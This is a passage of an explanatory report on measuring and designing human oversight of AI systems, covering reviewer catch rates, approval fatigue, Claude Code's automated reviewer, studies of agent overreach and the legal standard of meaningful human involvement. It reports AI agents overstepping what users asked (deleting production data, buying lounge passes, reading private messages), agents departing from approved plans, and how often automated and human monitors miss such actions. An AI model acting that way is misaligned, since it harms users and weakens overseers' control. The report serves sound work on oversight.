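The clerk should learn the correct answer after each seeded error, but confirming every correct approval could do harm. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision was associated with a larger shift in the criterion, probably because people nearly always learned that there had been nothing to find.

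### What airports have learned from test images

Airports have used seeded errors for years. A system called threat image projection adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the security officer notices. Under an EU rule that covers many airports, officers who fall below a minimum hit rate have to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

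In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. Fifty-one officers then judged 600 of the test images and considered 34% unrealistic. Some showed a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or a gun lying on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide it. The officers considered 65% of the images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with a bag.

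Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so the 88% likely overstates how often officers would find a real weapon. The scores are still useful for comparing officers, because those who do better on test images also do better on a separate certification test.

A payments office might test a clerk by planting errors in invoices. If every test invoice comes from a supplier the clerk has never heard of, or has a round total, the clerk will learn to spot tests instead of errors. Before using a batch of test invoices, the office can mix it with real mistakes from the past and ask an experienced colleague from another team to pick out the fakes. If the colleague does much better than chance, the fakes are too easy to recognize and the batch needs more work.

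### What times, edits and override logs show

A very short response time can prove that the clerk did not check, because nobody can compare an invoice with a purchase order in one second. A long response time is weaker evidence that the clerk did check, because the clerk may have been reading the invoice or answering the telephone.

In the coding study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the defect. A manager who saw only the times might also reward slowness, and speed can mislead too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

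A log of what reviewers open and click records activity that may have nothing to do with the error. Participants in the coding study did some checking beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, but fixed only 28 of the defects. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Running the supplied example again would not expose it, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. Participants were also confident in 79% of the tasks where they failed to fix the defect, so asking them how sure they were would not have helped much.

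Edit rates have a similar weakness. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which 20 doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. epocrates reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the doctors did not deal with the errors adequately. By those figures, 11 to 13 doctors edited a typical faulty draft, but only five to seven corrected the error, while the others changed something else.

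Correcting an error matters as much as detecting it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in an American food-assistance programme. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, instead of 80%, reviewing just the flagged cases brought only 17 jurisdictions to their target. The number was the same when the AI detected 60% of errors instead of 80%.

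An override log lists the proposals that the reviewer rejected or changed. Investigating each entry gives the false rejection rate and shows which errors the reviewer can recognise. It cannot give the catch rate, because the log omits the errors the reviewer missed. The number of overrides also depends on how many errors the AI makes, so a fall from 12 rejections a day to five could mean a better AI or a less careful reviewer. Seeded errors can distinguish between the two.

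### Calculate what the approval step is worth

The company can use both rates to calculate whether the clerk's approval is worth having. The table uses the original AI and a false rejection rate of 1%.

| Per day | Catch rate of 75% | Catch rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented | 6 × £500 = £3,000 | 0.8 × £500 = £400 |
| Cost of false rejections | 392 × 1% × £100 = £392 | £392 |
| Wages | £40 | £40 |
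| Net value | £2,568 gained | £32 lost |

The approval step breaks even when the losses it prevents equal the other two costs, which total £432. Catching all eight errors would save £4,000, so the break-even catch rate is 432 ÷ 4,000, or 10.8%. If the clerk rejected 3% of correct payments, the break-even rate would be about 30%.

The break-even point also determines how precise the test needs to be. The whole interval from 63% to 84% is far above the break-even catch rate of 10.8%, so the company can keep the approval step without planting another 180 errors to narrow the interval. With the improved AI, the break-even rate is about 88%, which is above the whole interval. The same 60 tests are therefore enough to suggest that approving every payment now costs more than it saves, provided that the clerk's catch rate has not risen.

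The company may not know that a wrong payment costs £500. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) suggests calculating the cost per error at which the decision would change. If the clerk catches six errors a day, that cost is £432 ÷ 6, or £72. A manager who is unsure whether the average loss is £300 or £700 can still be confident that it is more than £72.

A reviewer's catch rate can fall without the reviewer becoming careless. In one of Lijo's examples, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error in a draft that has one and ten to repair it, while an error that gets through wastes 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that level, a reviewer who weighs these times correctly lets errors through in about 0.85% of drafts, however good the AI is. If the AI's error rate fell from 2% to 1%, the reviewer's catch rate would fall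 from 58% to 15%, although no more errors would get through. These figures come from a mathematical model. Lijo has tested some of the model's predictions, but only on AI reviewers.

### Compare with the AI alone

The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". To show such an impact, a company has to know what would happen without the reviewer. Suppose a new screen raises the clerk's catch rate from 50% to 75%. The table gives the daily cost of missed errors, false rejections and wages.

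| | No reviewer | Clerk with old screen | Clerk with new screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI | £4,000 | £2,432 | £1,432 |
| Improved AI | £500 | £689 | £564 |

With the improved AI, a company would still lose £64 a day by having the clerk approve the payments, even on the new screen. It would miss this loss if it compared only the two screens, because the new one does better with either AI.

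The company can estimate the first column without releasing unchecked payments. It can save each proposal before the clerk sees it, then have an auditor thoroughly examine a random sample, whatever the clerk decided. The sample has to be large if errors are rare. If the auditor finds no errors in 400 payments, the AI's true error rate could still be as high as 0.75% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or three wrong payments a day. By the same calculation, the auditor would have to find no errors in about 1,020 payments to show that fewer than one in 340 is wrong. Below that rate, the approval step is no longer worth its cost if the clerk catches 75% of errors.

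The audit cannot show whether having a reviewer changes what other people do. Suppliers may prepare invoices more carefully, and fraudsters may try less often, if they know a person looks at each one. The company could test this by paying some small, regular bills without approval for a few months and checking whether more of the invoices it receives are wrong.

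## Decide when to stop asking for approval of each action

When the burden of approving each action outweighs the benefit, a company can drop the step and still keep some control by having people approve a plan, writing standing rules, using an automated reviewer, restricting what the AI can access, or checking the finished work. Anthropic made such a change to Claude Code in 2026 and published figures on how well its users had been reviewing actions.

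### How Claude Code stopped asking

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of the prompts. The figure was 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

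Users' settings are better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. By June, about half of the people who ran Claude Code from a terminal had written a rule that let some commands through without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Without an automated reviewer, those users' commands would have received hardly any review.

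Users said no much more often when Claude Code showed them a plan before starting work, rejecting 39% of plans. Part of the difference is in what a rejection means. The "no" option for a plan is "No, keep planning", so a user may choose it when the plan is harmless but not what they wanted. Still, users who reject that many plans must be reading at least some of them.

Anthropic introduced the automated reviewer as a preview in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would follow.

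Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most of those in the project folder without review, partly because programmers can inspect and undo such edits later. The automated reviewer judges most other actions, such as commands that delete data or send it elsewhere. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the reviewer. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

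### The test with 1,053 paid testers

To compare the automated reviewer with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The automated reviewer then judged the same commands.

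The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated reviewer blocked 89%. Anthropic's counts also show how often they agreed:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated reviewer blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Automated reviewer allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), six more than the automated reviewer alone. It would also have meant a prompt for every action.

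Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue probably explains part of the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers can leave it running. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, advertises that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions. This commercial interest is a reason to examine the design of the tests closely, but not to dismiss them.

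The code wasn't the testers' own, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. People working on their own projects would presumably be more careful, but even if they caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only 54%. More seriously, Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so nobody can calculate how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones.

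Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

This evidence is weaker than the test. The percentages describe flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use, and the grades depend on a model's judgement. Users also chose their own mode, and those who followed Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing high-stakes work by hand would have used manual approval where a mistake could do serious damage.

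The automated reviewer looked less reliable in an earlier test. In March, Anthropic tried it on 52 real cases of overreach (actions that went beyond what the user had asked for) from its own employees' sessions. The reviewer missed 17% of them, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30% because there were so few cases. In each case, an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

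In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to tidy something up has not necessarily agreed to a permanent deletion. The reviewer has to infer what the user meant from what they wrote, but the user already knows. A user who reads the approval prompt therefore has an advantage in judging consent that a better model may not remove.

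Anthropic strengthened the reviewer before August. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the share of invented attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Anthropic warns that these figures are not the miss rates in normal use, where the cases are different.

The company still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on). In March it wrote that automated review was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such changes. Its testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, but the advice makes sense if people follow it only for the few changes that matter, because someone who approves five actions a week has time to read them.

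One engineer in Vorwerck's article turns off automated review when working on live systems and checks each action by hand. Another has told the automated reviewer never to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their examples don't show how common these practices are.

### Standing rules that mostly said "ask"

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a different replacement on 113 Americans who do not write software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The task required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

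One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
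|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The difference from automated review was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

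The rules had little effect because few of them settled whether an action could go ahead. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through, participants had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically. Yan concludes that "ask" only postpones the decision, so it is not a neutral compromise between the other two options.

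Postponing the decision explains why rules blocked no more overreach than individual approval did, but not why they blocked less. Fatigue is an unlikely cause, because participants with rules saw fewer prompts and still approved more of the overreach. Selection explains some of the higher approval rate, since the people most opposed to an action could forbid it and never see a prompt. But the 40% block rate includes everything those "never" rules blocked, and it is still the lowest of the three groups. Perhaps having written rules made people feel that the important protection was already in place. The study wasn't designed to test this, and participants felt equally in control in all three groups.

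Broad categories also made firm rules unattractive. Choosing "never" in all four categories would have stopped all seven overreach actions, but also six of the 11 actions that the task required. That cannot be the full explanation, because 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask" for reading private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach. However, they could not have known in advance that every attempt to read private information would be overreach.

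### Why both studies can be right

Individual approval looks almost useless in Anthropic's study, but in Yan's it blocked the most overreach. Differences in what the automated reviewer could do explain much of this contradiction. In Claude Code, the reviewer blocks actions itself. In Yan's study, it could only allow an action or pass it to a person. It passed on all seven cases of overreach, and participants then approved 46% of them. If the reviewer had blocked everything it passed on, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three required actions. Yan's result is therefore not evidence that a person does better than an automated reviewer that can block actions.

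Participants also performed very differently in the two studies, blocking 60% of the overreach in Yan's and 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's. The share of bad actions may explain much of the gap. In Yan's simulated day, seven in 18 actions (39%) were bad, so participants had reason to expect trouble, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

The measure d′ separates a reviewer's judgement from their willingness to reject, so it can show how large this effect could be. Yan's participants who approved each action rejected 60% of the overreach and 6% of the required actions, a d′ of about 1.8. Someone with the same d′ who rejected only one harmless action in 500 would catch about 14% of the bad ones, almost exactly what Anthropic's testers achieved. The two sets of actions were too different for this to be more than an illustration, but it shows that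 equally good judgement can produce both results.

The number of prompts supports the same conclusion. Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions in a session of about 11 minutes. Some of Anthropic's testers had already answered 50 prompts when the dangerous one appeared, and a working developer may answer hundreds in a day.

The kind of user also matters. In these two studies, people without software backgrounds did far better than the testers. They read descriptions such as "Post publicly that you're going traveling", which anyone can judge, while the testers had to notice what was wrong with a line of code in the middle of another task. Anthropic, however, argues that approving each action works in Claude Code only because its typical user can read commands, and that office workers need a fixed boundary.

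The studies also counted different things as failures. Most people would want to stop a command that destroys their work. But in Yan's study, 30 of the 34 participants who approved each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have liked the idea. If people are entitled to decide their own affairs, some of Yan's "failures" were legitimate choices.

Neither group had anything real to lose, so low stakes cannot explain the gap. The combined evidence favours individual approval when prompts are few, bad proposals are fairly common and the reviewer can understand the consequence at a glance. The payments clerk, who sees 400 prompts a day with errors in 2% of them, is in a situation much closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

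### What the replacements leave to a person

Each replacement keeps some decisions for people and gives up others, and each remains human control only under certain conditions.

| Replacement | What a person decides | What goes ahead without approval | When it is still human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Whether the approach is right | The individual steps | The person understands the plan, and the agent asks again before departing from it |
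| Standing rules | Which classes of action to allow, forbid or ask about | Everything under "allow" | The rules settle the important cases, and the person can change them |
| Automated review with escalation | The cases the reviewer passes on | Everything the reviewer allows | Someone knows what the reviewer misses, answers for it and can stop the agent |
| Limits on reach | Which files, accounts and websites the AI can use | Everything inside the limits | The person who set the limits could accept the worst outcome they permit |
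| Review of finished work | Whether to keep the result | Everything until the review | The person can see the effects and undo them |

Most of these put people on the loop for individual actions. Someone who approves a plan is in the loop for the plan but at most on the loop for its steps.

A person on the loop has little control over an agent if they don't watch what it does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right, but the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply technical information or corrections and to deal with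 an agent that was slow or doing too much. People who interrupt to improve the work may still miss a harmful action.

### Approve the plan

Approving a plan replaces dozens of decisions with one, at a point when changing course is easy. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a research prototype of a web agent, the user edits the proposed steps and then clicks "Accept Plan". The designers expected this to let people watch the work less closely. Many experienced users seem to want something similar. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey in which 11 of 21 preferred an agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

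The 39% rejection rate suggests that people take plans more seriously than commands, but they don't always read the plans. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *Waypoint*. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them with little scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One later worked out that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes. Another had got into the habit of pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" after repeated confirmations.

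Some of them had a reasonable excuse, since they expected to inspect the code afterwards or could easily undo the work. But they may then mistake the approved plan for a record of what the agent did. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of almost 17,000 runs in which agents often departed from their plans.

Felder and colleagues also built a tool that lists a plan's assumptions, decisions and tests so that developers can comment on each. Sixteen developers compared it with the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the new tool, more of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to check it, and they felt more in control. They also spent longer reviewing, so a better plan, like the better approval screens, saves effort only if it replaces many smaller decisions.

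Approving a plan works better for an agent that is moving the company's accounts to new software than for one that makes payments, because each payment is separate. The finance manager could approve the order of the steps and when the agent deletes the old records, and require it to ask again before any deletion that isn't in the plan.

### Write rules that settle something

Yan's participants left most decisions open because their only firm choices were "always" and "never" for a broad category. Narrower rules are easier to commit to. The company might allow payments under £200 to suppliers it has paid for more than a year, forbid payments to accounts outside the supplier records, and ask about the rest. Before anyone saves the rules, the software could apply them to last month's payments and show how many it would have allowed, blocked or held for the clerk. A manager who sees that "ask"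 would have produced 380 prompts a day may want to change the rules.

Yan suggests that software could also propose rules based on past approvals. If a user has repeatedly approved messages to the same person, it could offer to allow them in future without asking. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. So if the clerk has approved 20 payments to one supplier, an auditor could confirm that they were correct before the software offers a rule, to avoid basing it on careless approvals.

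Salerno and colleagues also recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting the approach behind it. A clerk who rejects a payment because the amount is wrong wants the AI to correct it and try again. If the clerk suspects the supplier, the AI should not propose a different amount. Two buttons, "fix this" and "stop paying this supplier", would let the clerk tell the AI which they mean.

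Important rules belong in the settings. The automated reviewer in Claude Code applies a limit such as "don't push" when the user types it into the conversation. But Claude Code may shorten a long conversation and lose the message, so Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to forbid the action with a rule in the settings.

### Let an automated reviewer choose what people see

An automated reviewer can block an action or pass it to a person. If it passes bad proposals on instead of blocking them, they make up a larger share of what the person sees, which counteracts the tendency to overlook rare errors.

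Claude Code's reviewer works in two stages, and Anthropic published its error rates in March. The first stage, a quick filter, missed 6.6% of real overreach and flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second stage then rechecked the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of overreach missed to 17%. If the invented company had a reviewer with the same rates, it could use both stages, or use only the first and have the clerk check the flagged actions. Rates from coding may not hold for payments, so the table shows only how the arithmetic works.

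| Per day, with the original AI | Both stages | Quick filter only |
|---|---|---|
| Payments flagged | 8 | 41 |
| Wrong payments among them | 6.6 (81%) | 7.5 (18%) |
| Clerk's time for each flagged payment | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |

Either way, the clerk would have enough time to check each payment properly and would find errors in far more than the present 2% of them. The quick filter shows the clerk more of the errors but relies more on the clerk to catch them. The clerk would have to catch about 89% of the wrong payments on the filter's list to stop as many as the two stages would stop on their own.

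Yan's participants approved nearly half of the overreaching actions, even though a model had already flagged them as doubtful. The prompts described each action in the same words as for the other groups and didn't explain why the model had flagged it. A flagged payment should therefore be shown with the specific problem, such as "account number differs from the supplier's record", and should stay blocked until the clerk resolves it.

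An automated reviewer may also share the payments AI's mistakes. If both rely on the same misread figure, the reviewer will confirm the error. The reviewer needs the original invoice, and the company should test the reviewer on the same seeded errors as the clerk. The company should worry about errors that both the reviewer and the clerk miss, like the 110 commands that got past everyone in Anthropic's test.

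### Limit what the AI can reach

People can also limit what an agent can do and then stop supervising much of its work. Anthropic offers Claude Code users a sandbox, where the agent can use only the folders and network addresses the user specifies. Commands inside the sandbox run without asking for approval. According to Anthropic, this reduced approval prompts by 84%.

A limit enforced by the operating system does not depend on the user staying alert, and it holds whether the agent has made a mistake or followed a bad instruction. But it cannot distinguish wanted from unwanted actions within the limit. An agent allowed to write to a folder can ruin everything in it, and one allowed to pay listed suppliers can pay one of them twice.

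For payments, the most valuable limit would be one set at the bank that lets the AI pay only accounts already on the supplier list. A payment on a forged invoice with a new account number would then fail even if nobody noticed the forgery. The clerk would still approve changes to the list, but with perhaps a few a week, there would be time to telephone the supplier about each one and get information that the AI lacks.

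Developers seem to want such limits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the answers, developers wanted agents to be bounded, observable or reversible, as well as reliable.

### Review the finished work

Checking the result is often the most natural form of review, because people can judge a working program or a finished report more easily than the commands that produced it. One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line.

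However, the result may not show everything the agent did. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who said they carefully checked all or nearly all of an agent's code still often let some kind of action through with little scrutiny. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did so more often than those who did not. The survey cannot show why, but it suggests that awareness alone may not be enough.

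Reviewing actions later does not eliminate fatigue either. Felder and colleagues cite research in which people who saw more code changes made by agents came to approve more of them and comment less.

An organisation can leave more of its review to the end when fewer of an agent's actions are irreversible. In a sample of almost a million agent actions through Anthropic's programming interface, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. If that rate held for an agent that takes 200 actions a day, asking only about irreversible actions would mean one or two prompts a day. This is only a rough guide to how few prompts might be enough, because an AI model classified the actions and reversible actions can also do harm.

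Payments are hard to reverse, so the company should require approval for large ones before they are sent, rather than review them that evening. It could review small, regular bills after paying them and recover any errors from the supplier's next invoice. It should also decide beforehand when to start asking for approval again. Based on the earlier costs, it should do so if auditors find that more than about one in 340 unapproved payments is wrong.

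## Meet the legal standard and settle who is responsible

The invented company can stop having the clerk approve small payments whenever its figures justify it, because the main rules on automated decisions protect individuals and most suppliers are companies. A lender has less freedom. Suppose the clerk moves to a lender where an AI scores 400 loan applications a day and recommends granting or refusing each one. The clerk still has two hours, or 18 seconds per application, and must click before an applicant gets an answer. In the EU and the UK, the lender's duties depend on whether that click counts as human involvement.

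### When a click doesn't count

Article 22 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

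Early on, regulators rejected the idea that a lender could avoid the word "solely" by putting a person at the end of the process and calling the decision human. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, summarised its own guidance and that of its EU counterparts. Under that guidance, reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They need the "authority and competence" to go against it, and their involvement must be "active and not just a token gesture".

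The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the same idea in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said its staff had reviewed those decisions, but the court was not persuaded that the review had been much more than symbolic.

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or poor customer reviews, and permanently removed some whose reviews stayed poor. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, calls the fine the second-largest penalty under European privacy law. Uber has appealed. The authority found that these decisions were fully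 automated, so the case does not show how much human review would have been enough.

### When the score is already the decision

A lender might also argue that the AI only produces a score, and that the decision comes later. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had turned down a person known as OQ after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA.

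The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, there would be a gap in the law, because the agency could say that it had only prepared a decision, and the applicant could not get an explanation from the bank, which had not calculated the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

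The ruling sets no limit on how often a bank may follow a score before its reliance becomes too heavy. The CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes scores that play "a determining role". A reviewer who examines every file and agrees with an accurate score 97% of the time is arguably still making the decision. But a lender that refuses almost everyone with a low score will need evidence that somebody considered more than the score. The ruling also matters to companies that sell scores, because a customer's careless approval step can make the score itself a regulated decision.

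### The British test

The UK has written the regulators' idea into law. Under *Rights of the data subject*, a chapter of the UK's version of the GDPR, a decision has counted as solely automated since 5 February 2026 if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

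The same reform now lets UK organisations make most significant decisions without human involvement, provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. A UK lender can therefore choose between real human review and openly automated decisions with these safeguards.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which covers automated decision-making (ADM), gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The table applies them to the clerk.

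| The reviewer should | The clerk with 18 seconds per loan |
|---|---|
| Assess the decision at a point where this can change the outcome | Clicks in time, but assesses very little |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Yes, if the "reject" button works |
| Have the discretion and authority to alter the decision | Doubtful if every change needs a manager's consent |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Knows the screen, but not the AI's typical mistakes |
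| Take account of the relevant data and factors | No, because the clerk sees only a score and a summary |

The ICO says reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as human involvement either, because designers finish before anyone applies. The law therefore still treats decisions about people as automated under several replacements for individual approval, such as standing rules and automated reviewers, even when these give the organisation good control.

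The law does not always cover software that applies a fixed rule. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and software applies that rule, the ICO considers that a person made the decision. An AI that weighs an applicant's spending habits, however, makes its own evaluation.

These criteria come from draft guidance published on 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is also due. Arnold & Porter expects the code to carry more weight than guidance because courts will have to take it into account (*The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026).

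### One reviewer, two kinds of decision

The ICO published its findings on recruitment on the same day as the draft guidance. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that more than 30 employers took part voluntarily. Most thought their software only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose the candidates. The ICO concluded that in practice many of these decisions were solely automated.

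In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as automated, even though the manager clicked on each one. The same process can therefore include both human and automated decisions, and rejected candidates are the most likely to get an automated one.

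The same would happen at the lender if the clerk read the applications that the AI scored as borderline but accepted its recommended refusals without properly checking them. An average review time would hide this, so the lender should separately measure how long the clerk spends on recommended refusals and how often the clerk reverses them.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems as well as individual decisions. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes many systems for assessing credit and choosing job candidates. A "provider" develops the system or has it developed, and a "deployer" uses it. The table summarises the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026.

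| Clause | Requirement | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | The design, including the interface, lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use | The payslip appears beside the income the AI read from it |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | Somebody checks whether refusals fall unfairly on one group |
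| 14(3) | Measures match the risk, autonomy and context. The provider builds them in, specifies them for the deployer to carry out, or does both | The vendor builds the screen and specifies a maximum caseload |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits and watch for anomalies | The clerk knows that the AI often misjudges self-employed people |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Training covers the tendency to accept wrong scores |
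| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | The clerk knows what a score of 620 means |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The clerk can grant a loan that the AI would refuse |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene or bring the system to a safe halt | The clerk can pause all decisions after a faulty update |
| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum | Does not apply |

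Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output, except in biometric identification. A lender could comply by having a person on the loop who monitors the system and can stop it. That lender would still be making solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, and would need one of the three exceptions. A lender whose staff review every loan may fall outside Article 22 but still breach Article 14 if the screen makes errors impossible to see.

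Clause 14(4)(b) is unusual because it names a psychological tendency, automation bias. It requires the provider to enable people to "remain aware" of this bias. That is a weak remedy, since the doctors trained in the use of AI still reasoned worse when its advice contained errors. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the duty falls mainly on the provider, although the deployer controls some causes of the bias, such as workload and incentives. They suggest that the technical standards that put the Act into practice should refer to current research on how people work with AI and hold both parties to account.

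Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mondaq lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. The postponement does not affect the GDPR, so a European lender cannot wait until 2027 to check whether its clerk reads the applications.

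### California's three conditions

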